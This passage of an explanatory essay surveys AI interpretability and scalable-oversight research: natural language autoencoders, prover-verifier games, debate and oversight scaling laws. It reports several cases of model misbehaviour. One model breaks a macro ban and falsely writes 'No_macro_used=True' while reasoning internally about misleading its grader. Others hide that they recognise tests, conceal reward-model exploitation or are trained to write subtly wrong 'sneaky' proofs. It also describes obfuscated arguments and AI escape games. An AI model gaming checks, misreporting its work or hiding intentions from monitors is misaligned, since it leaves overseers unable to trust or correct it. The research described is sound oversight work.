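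This objective does not require the description to be in English, or even to be about the activation's meaning. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the score improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of texts, written by Claude Opus 4.5. This step alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then penalised the verbalizer for straying far from the style of the summaries. The instructions for these summaries asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" as it read. The researchers admit that this wording is leading and introduces unknown biases.

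### What the descriptions revealed about Claude

Anthropic used the method in its safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, Russian appeared in the descriptions even before the user mentioned vodka, and long before the reply began. The researchers suspected that some training data paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, and they later found such data.

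In another test, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only when the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A monitor that only searched the descriptions for "deception" would have raised a false alarm.

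The method also revealed cheating by another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions for a training task prohibited macros, but the model used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The descriptions of its internals contained reasoning about how to mislead a grader, none of which appeared in what the model wrote.

#### Signs that a model recognises a test

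Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better as a result. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of Claude's internals contained signs that it recognised it was being tested in 16% of cases on a test of destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned this in writing. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations.

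To get these figures, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. The choice of 50 is arbitrary, so the percentages are useful mainly for comparisons. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, this procedure flagged fewer transcripts than a simple search for written suspicions of being tested, because the suspicions took up a small part of long replies and the random points mostly missed them.

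Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect this. When they made the prompts more realistic, signs in the descriptions that the model recognized a test became rarer or stayed equally common. When they pushed the model's activations towards or away from those associated with being tested, the signs became more or less frequent, as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that an internal state that merely tracks how artificial a prompt looks would respond in the same ways. The descriptions evidently track something related to testing, but the experiments don't show that it is a belief about being tested.

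#### Finding a hidden motive

The researchers also gave AI auditors a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that score AI answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditors had to discover the motive behind this behaviour. According to Anthropic, auditors with the new method succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

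That is a large improvement, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on the choice of layer. The researchers used one just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a relevant feature. The output of autoencoders trained on the usual layer, two-thirds of the way through the network, mentioned some of the odd preferences but never the reward models. An auditor of a new model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

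### Descriptions that identify without being true

Because the verbalizer and reconstructor are trained together, they could develop a private code that looks like ordinary English. To check for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. If the wording or order had carried hidden information, the reconstruction score should have fallen sharply, but it fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Cutting a description to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but this also removed ordinary content. The researchers think enough further training would probably produce a code.

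The descriptions contained many false claims, and training hardly changed how many. For example, for a text about Korean history, the verbalizer named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for themes and looks for independent confirmation. However, the researchers could measure these patterns only for claims about the text, which anyone can check, so they don't know whether claims about a model's plans follow them.

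Writing quality declined steadily during training, which didn't directly reward it. This is a drawback for a method whose main appeal is that people can read the results.

Šekrst and Geld mainly object that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation. Suppose the verbalizer writes "mentions King Jungjong" for every text about Korea's Joseon dynasty. The reconstructor can learn to treat this phrase as a sign of the dynasty and rebuild the activation well, even though most of the texts never mention the king. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev. Its descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

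Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and found that removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one. This is some evidence that truth helps reconstruction, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

#### Editing a description to change behaviour

Interventions provide better evidence. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions at the end of that line suggested it was going to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words to match, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended the next line with "mouse" or "house".

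This edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided that problem. Opus had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to replace the reward with a penalty, without specifying which number to choose, and Opus gave odd numbers much more often. The setup was fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

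Šekrst and Geld accept that the internal state affects the choice, but argue that it could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs rather than a belief about rewards. This distinction may not matter much for a monitor, because if a state reliably leads to cheating, the monitor can use it whatever it is called. It matters more when people want to infer what the model would do in a new situation.

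#### Higher scores and less useful descriptions

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether better reconstruction makes the descriptions more useful to auditors. They trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, over 500 rounds. In the first 100 rounds, performance improved on every test. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to reveal how the model had solved a mathematics problem or when a text's author had lived.

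Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces information useful to an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding the activation. For example, a verbalizer could do well by repeating the text the model had just read, which would reveal nothing about the model's reasoning.

They also added a reward for claims that another language model could verify against the text, and a penalty for false claims. Using both for fifty rounds at the end of training made the claims substantially more accurate. When they used both throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, presumably because a vague claim is harder to refute. The reward doesn't cover claims about a model's intentions, which can't be confirmed from the text.

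### An explainer as opaque as the model it explains

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes. If nobody can explain how Claude's weights turn a prompt into an answer, the same is true of how the verbalizer's weights turn an activation into a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer a black box and note that it could infer things the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this.

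The method therefore gains capability by giving up an understandable mechanism, and the case for it rests entirely on evidence. The opacity does little harm when a description leads to something people can check. Anthropic's researchers didn't have to trust the verbalizer about the replies in Russian, because they used its description as a tip and found the faulty training data.

A reassuring description is much harder to use. If the verbalizer doesn't mention a plan to cheat, there may be no plan, or the plan may be at another layer or in the part that the reconstruction misses. The verbalizer may also have a blind spot like those of Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators who have heard that the method reveals a model's thoughts will treat a description that mentions no wrongdoing as proof that there is none.

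The verbalizer also produces too much text for people to read in full. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens, which a quick reader would need around 250 hours to read. In practice another language model has to read most of the descriptions, which adds a second opaque monitor.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the volume of descriptions by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. This helped when information persisted through a passage, as when Qwen invented records because a tool was broken. It was worse at revealing the secret words of Taboo models, because those words showed up mainly at the start of a reply and disappeared in the average.

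### What can be put into words

Even a perfect explainer might be limited if some of a model's internal states have no good description in words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) looks for the states that a model is ready to express. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates an activation's average effect, across many contexts, on what the model eventually writes. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that this identifies the concepts an activation is "poised to verbalize". For example, if a pattern tends to make "France" more likely later on, the lens associates that pattern with France.

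The researchers call the set of these patterns the J-space. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place it in a band of intermediate layers. According to *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a summary of the research, these patterns are smaller than others in the network but play a causal part in reasoning. Once the pattern for France is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more advanced abilities.

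This is encouraging for monitors that look for plans. If flexible reasoning depends on states that a model can put into words, a plan that requires such reasoning should produce states that an explainer can describe. But most of what the model does, including writing fluently and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. If training made a particular cheat habitual, a coding agent might carry it out without any state that words describe well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly warn that a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, may be unable to name the trigger even when other tools can detect it.

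However, an explainer may be able to describe more than a model is ready to say. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge when a passage had been written and what its author's native language was. Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the passage itself, so the activations contained information that it didn't use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the passages alone, so descriptions would help a model like that less.

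### Small explainers whose claims data can test

Transluce, an AI research organisation, wants to build fairly small, specialised explainers. It argues that many facts about an AI system are hard to discover but easy to verify. For example, a description of a neuron can be used to predict when the neuron will be active, and a program can check that prediction against records of the neuron's activity on any amount of text. Each check produces training data without human labelling.

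Transluce used such comparisons to score candidate labels and trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on the best ones. The trained model wrote better labels than GPT-4, which Transluce thinks is probably about ten times as large. For this task, specialised training more than made up for a lack of general ability, so the result counts against a broad version of the capability premise. People also have a reason to rely on this explainer without understanding it, because its claims have passed tests against real data. But labelling a neuron is far easier than explaining why an agent made a subtle change to a large program, and nobody has shown that a small explainer can do the harder task.

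One reader of the proposal asked whether the explainer might learn to write labels that sound good to a language model but not to people. A founder of Transluce replied that the score depends on the neuron's actual activity, so sounding good does not raise a label's score. But he conceded that a language model converts each label into predictions, and that training was probably favouring labels that suited this model. Spot checks still suggested that higher-scoring labels were better.

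Another researcher pointed to misconduct that is hard to verify even after someone has found it, such as a cheat that fools expert programmers. The founder hopes that explainers can break such cases into simpler concepts and check each one. This may work for some cheats, but as Neel Nanda observed about interpretability in general, pieces that each make sense can still combine in surprising ways.

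The same researcher worried that a more capable model would learn to deceive its explainer, particularly if developers trained the model against the explainer's verdicts. Using the explainer only for audits would give the model fewer chances to learn this, but developers would lose much of the explainer's value as a guide to training. Transluce's founder does expect a small explainer to be less likely than a copy of the monitored model to develop strange properties.

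The proposal is limited by which claims data can test. Records show when a neuron was active and what a text contained. Experiments can test some claims about causes, and Anthropic's researchers ran such a test by changing a reward to a penalty. But no record shows what a model intends to do in a situation it has never faced.

Transluce also proposes to judge an explainer by how many questions about the monitored system people answer correctly after using it. An explainer that was merely persuasive, like the models that misled Wen and colleagues' judges, would do badly on this test, provided the testers knew the right answers.

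## Methods that let a weaker judge check a stronger system

Transluce's small explainers depend on claims that are hard to discover but easy to test. If enough of what AI systems do is like this, a much less capable monitor could still be reliable, because it would only have to check work it couldn't have done itself. In the argument's terms, d would be large. Researchers in scalable oversight have tried to bring this about. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the best-known methods as using competition between AI models to bring out information that a weaker judge might otherwise miss.

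### Checking an answer and questioning its author

Factoring is the standard example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. To find the factors of 8,051 by trial, a person would divide it by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and succeed at the 23rd prime number, 83. To check the answer, they only have to multiply 83 by 97. The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the number. No publicly known method can factor RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, in a practical amount of time, but a laptop could check a proposed pair of factors in well under a second.

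If someone says that a coding agent's repair is faulty and supplies an input on which the program fails, anyone can confirm the fault by running the program on that input. A monitor's report that nothing is wrong can't be checked this way, because no single input can prove that a repair has no faults.

Questioning can establish claims that no single piece of evidence would settle. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says they are different colours. The man puts them behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and asks the friend whether they have changed places. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers are therefore excellent evidence of a difference the man can't see.

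In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that a verifier with limited time can check any claim that a computer could settle with limited memory, even if settling it would take longer than the age of the universe. The verifier does this by asking a stronger system randomly chosen questions. "Limited" here means growing no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For example, the verifier could check a claim that the first player can force a win in a complicated board game with a limited number of moves.

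The proof turns the claim into statements about polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 5x + 1. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than ten points. If the prover lies about such a polynomial and the verifier tests it at a point chosen at random from a million, the verifier has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing the lie.

Real tasks may not meet this proof's requirements. Nobody knows how to turn "the agent did not mislead the user" into polynomials. The verifier must apply the rules without error, which people often fail to do. The prover must also be able to answer whatever the verifier asks, which can take far more computation than reaching the original answer.

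### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A prover-verifier game uses training instead of the polynomials. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large OpenAI model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They wanted the verifier to accept the prover's correct solutions and reject any incorrect solution a similar prover could produce.

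The prover has to convince the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with incorrect ones in its sneaky role. Each round of training has two stages.

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds, so it sees the tricks that worked before.
2. The prover, told which role to play, writes a batch of solutions for the new verifier to score. A solution that scores below the batch average earns −1. One that scores above it earns the difference if it suits the role, and loses the difference if it doesn't.

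Suppose the average score is 0.5 and a solution scores 2. The helpful prover gains 1.5 if the solution is correct and loses 1.5 if it is wrong. The sneaky prover's gains and losses are reversed.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtle. In one problem, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The prover added up the areas correctly, then wrote that 1,150 divided by 400 is 3.25 and rounded this up to four gallons. The true figure is 2.875, so they need three gallons and should pay $75 each, but the prover's answer was $100 each.

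Over the rounds, newly trained attackers generally needed more training to fool the verifier. This worked for verifiers that used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training computation, so on this task a monitor could be much less capable than the system it checked. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions became near-gibberish. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both cases. They also suspect that a very small verifier may be incapable of checking the work, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very like itself.

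#### The human trial and the legibility tax

The verifier stood in for people, so the researchers also asked 75 people to judge solutions, giving them 45 seconds per solution. They left out four people whose judgements were no better than chance.

When training rewarded only correct answers, the model began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible. People judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly. By the last round of the prover-verifier game, by contrast, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as those from before training, and many more of the solutions were correct.

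A separate pilot suggested that the sneaky prover's later solutions also fooled people more often. This is weak evidence because only ten people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) put it at about 20 percentage points, from 80% of answers correct to 60%, in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

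In return for the tax, people get a solution they can follow and check line by line, even though they still don't understand how the prover found it or how the verifier scores it. However, Kirchner and colleagues needed an answer key to train both models. In subjects without one, they can only hope that the prover will still write solutions people can check. They also point out that some judgements, such as recognising a face, are hard to justify in words.

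### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues thought their result might overstate how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write checkable solutions, because their prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee separated the two jobs. They trained a solver only to get answers right, then froze it and trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them. The translator must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky version of the translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers, and is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

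The solver and translator had 7 billion weights and the verifier had 1.5 billion. The table shows how many answers were correct on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver, after translation | 56.9% |
| Prover from an ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The prover in the ordinary game scored 34.7 points below the solver. With translation, the gap was 0.1 points, more than 99% smaller. This comparison may overstate the benefit of translation, because the prover in the ordinary game could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its poor score. They also ran no human trial, and their impression that the translations became shorter and better organised comes from reading samples.

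The translator has to preserve the solver's answer but not its method. A person who checks a translated proof learns whether the answer is right, which is often all they need, but learns little about how the solver reached it. A monitor looking for signs of cheating would do better to read the solver's own chain of thought. Using two models helps here because a company could train only the translation to be readable and leave the solver's reasoning alone.

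### Debate

Debate is meant to work without known correct answers to check against. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The judge may be far less capable than either agent, but each agent faces an equally capable opponent that has a reason to expose its mistakes.

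*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One agent proposes a large change to a program, and a second claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing its steps, and the second disputes a step that relies on a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can settle the dispute by checking which version the company runs, without reading the rest of the program.

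The judge in this example understands one small fact and why the dispute depends on it. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman hopes that every answer people rely on can ultimately be based on something a person fully understood. This would satisfy the reliance premise without anyone having to understand the whole answer.

A debate can be much shorter than the argument it tests. Suppose an agent reports the result of a calculation with 1,048,576 steps. It states the intermediate result at the halfway point, its opponent says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. After twenty rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check. If both agents have unlimited computing power, a judge with limited time can settle the same large class of problems as Shamir's verifier.

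#### Flaws that nobody can locate

The opponent in that calculation can find the wrong half by redoing the work. But when Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges, in *Debate update*, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments.

Factoring again provides a simple example. A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no factors other than 1 and itself. It picks a number X and makes two claims: there is no factor below X, and there is none above it. Its opponent can run a quick test that proves factors exist without finding them, so one of the claims must be false. But the opponent would have to find a factor to tell which one. If the opponent guesses, the dishonest debater splits the range the opponent picked in two and makes the same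 claims about each half.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this argument to fool a judge, because the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether factors exist. The judge had no similar clue in the physics arguments. To build an argument like those, the dishonest debater repeatedly adds a claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The argument then almost certainly contains false claims, but the dishonest debater doesn't know which they are.

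Honest arguments can look much the same, because they may also be long, with many steps that all have to be right. A dishonest critic can then say that there must be a mistake somewhere. In the physics debates, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step before the scoring favoured the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

This greatly reduces what debate can guarantee. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could have verified with that power. Experts often know things but can't give an argument for them that a layperson could follow and that the experts themselves could search for errors. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that an argument may be far too long for an AI system to write out in a form a person can judge,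 even if the form another AI system can judge is short.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras developed a form of debate that avoids the problem by having the debater write out the full argument. In the programming example, the first agent would have to explain how every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This gives up the short debate that was the method's main attraction.

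#### Estimating instead of pointing

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded in 2025 by dividing the work differently. One agent, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only gives a probability that each claim is true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and they break that claim down in the same way until they reach one that a person can judge. If the prover got the direction right, it scores in proportion to the error it exposed.

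Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of them false, and neither agent knows which. In ordinary debate, the honest side would have to find the false claim. Here the estimator can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover uses the same trick on that claim, the next estimate will probably be off by 1 point at most. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument that confuses both sides.

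The estimator could also defeat an honest prover by giving low probabilities to everything. To prevent this, the protocol increases the rewards each round, so that an honest prover can recover its losses when a person finally confirms its claim. This works only if the argument is stable. Let ε be the largest chance that any one of the smaller claims is wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

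Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most published studies support a drug. If two-thirds do, critics would have to overturn a quarter of those to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. The claim rests on many separate pieces of evidence and can survive some mistakes.

In a strict proof, such as the calculation with about a million steps, both halves have to be right each time, so ρ is 2. An honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument is broken down. With twenty halvings, this is 1/2²¹, or about one in two million. The estimator's errors would have to be smaller still, and the computation it needs in the proof grows with the inverse square of the error allowed, here by a factor of more than four trillion. Checking all million steps would take less computation.

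The method is therefore best suited to arguments with plenty of overlapping support. The protocol rejects fragile arguments even when they are true. This is the safer mistake for a monitor, but it could mean rejecting a lot of honest work. The theorem also assumes that the person judges the last claim correctly. The July 2026 version corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

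### How well judges do in practice

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read but the judge had not. A program checked whether each passage the debaters quoted was in the text. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge can question a single model that argues for one of the two possible answers. That answer is correct half the time.

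| What the judge had | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A consultant | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because persuasive models gained more from arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. When a consultant argued without an opponent, greater persuasiveness made the judges less accurate. Wen and colleagues found that training can make models better at misleading people, and these results suggest that an opponent can partly offset this effect.

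But these judges could have understood the story if they had been given it. A verified quotation is strong evidence about a story, and similar evidence is available for few of the questions people would ask a much more capable system.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. In some tasks the debaters had an article the judge couldn't see, while in others the judge had the same information as the debaters and was simply a weaker model. Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all nine tasks. It also did better than a judge answering alone on the tasks with a hidden article, but had little or no advantage on the others. Judges who could read the article were more accurate than those who only followed a debate about it.

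The second comparison matters most for the capability premise and gives it some support. An opponent's objections are useful only if the judge can tell which side is right about them. Kenton and colleagues remain hopeful, partly because their debaters and judges had not been trained for those roles. In their experiments, stronger debaters also led to modestly more accurate judgements.

Results since then have been mixed. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared many pairs of debaters and judges. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at deceiving them. On another set of questions, the capability of either side made hardly any difference. In the 2026 comparison of monitoring strategies, debate helped GPT-4o more than the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

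### Critics and imperfect teachers

Using a critique model is simpler than running a debate. The model reads another model's work and points out possible faults, and a person decides whether each one is real. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists self-critique, in which a model criticises its own output, as a proposed method of scalable oversight. For the coding agent, a critic might write that line 212 redefines "equals", and a programmer can then read that line in a few seconds, even if they would never have found it in a large program.

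The programmer then understands the fault, though not how the critic found it. As with the explainer models, finding no fault is less informative than finding one, especially when a model critiques its own work, because it has the same blind spots in both roles. Critics also need realistic faults to learn from, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest that sneaky provers could supply them.

When a model's objection is itself hard to assess, a second model can criticise it, and the method begins to turn into debate. People can also gain from a model that has no opponent. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who could chat with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they had done without it. Kenton and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with model judges, letting a consultant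 argue for whichever answer it preferred. The judges were equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. A person who questions an unreliable assistant well can apparently benefit from it, but a weak judge may adopt its mistakes.

In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one instead of having its individual answers checked. They then test whether the strong model, which has already learned a great deal from text, becomes more accurate than the weaker one. This can happen because the strong model may already have the relevant knowledge, in which case the labels only need to indicate the task. The strong model also may not copy errors that follow no pattern.

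Researchers measure success by the share of the gap in performance that the strong model recovers:

share recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

People could train a capable monitor this way by labelling the transcripts they understand and hoping the monitor generalises correctly to the rest. But a strong student may learn to predict the labellers' mistakes instead of the truth, like the reporter in the vault. The labellers would understand their labels but not the resulting monitor. The method also gives them no readable evidence for the monitor's verdicts, so their only reason to rely on it would be that it had passed good enough tests.

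### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how far a weaker overseer can fall behind. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in points into a probability of winning. If the overseer's rating in a particular game is G and its opponent's is H, then:

probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind.

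A 400-point gap in general ability can be a larger or smaller gap in skill at a particular game. The researchers took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, and used the results of four games to work out how that rating translates into skill at overseeing or evading oversight. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the overseer's general rating is 400 points lower.

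| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret opponent among a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate appears to have by far the highest success rate, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. Success rates generally fell further as the capability gap between the judge and the system widened.

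The estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill on either side. If the game favours neither side, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each have a 24% chance of success, so both succeed only about 6% of the time, and the intermediate model makes things worse. But if the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, while two steps, each with a 76% chance, both succeed 58% of the time. An intermediate overseer therefore helps when the game favours the overseer.

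These figures come from simple games between models from 2025 or earlier, in which the opponents were following instructions to deceive. Some of the results also reflect skills other than deception. In Backdoor Code, more capable opponents won more often mainly because more of their hidden flaws worked, and the flaws that worked were no harder to notice. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how reliable a real monitor would be, since it might have help from logs, tests or people.

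The curves are more informative than the percentages because they show that reliability in these games declined gradually, at a rate that depended on the task, whereas the argument treats d as a sharp limit. A company could therefore choose tasks and rules that favour the overseer, as the designers of debate and prover-verifier games try to do. But nested oversight makes the problem of understanding worse. A person might understand the first overseer's evidence, but would have to trust each later overseer because the one before it had approved it. If each of ten such steps succeeded 95% of the time, all ten would succeed only about 60% of the time.
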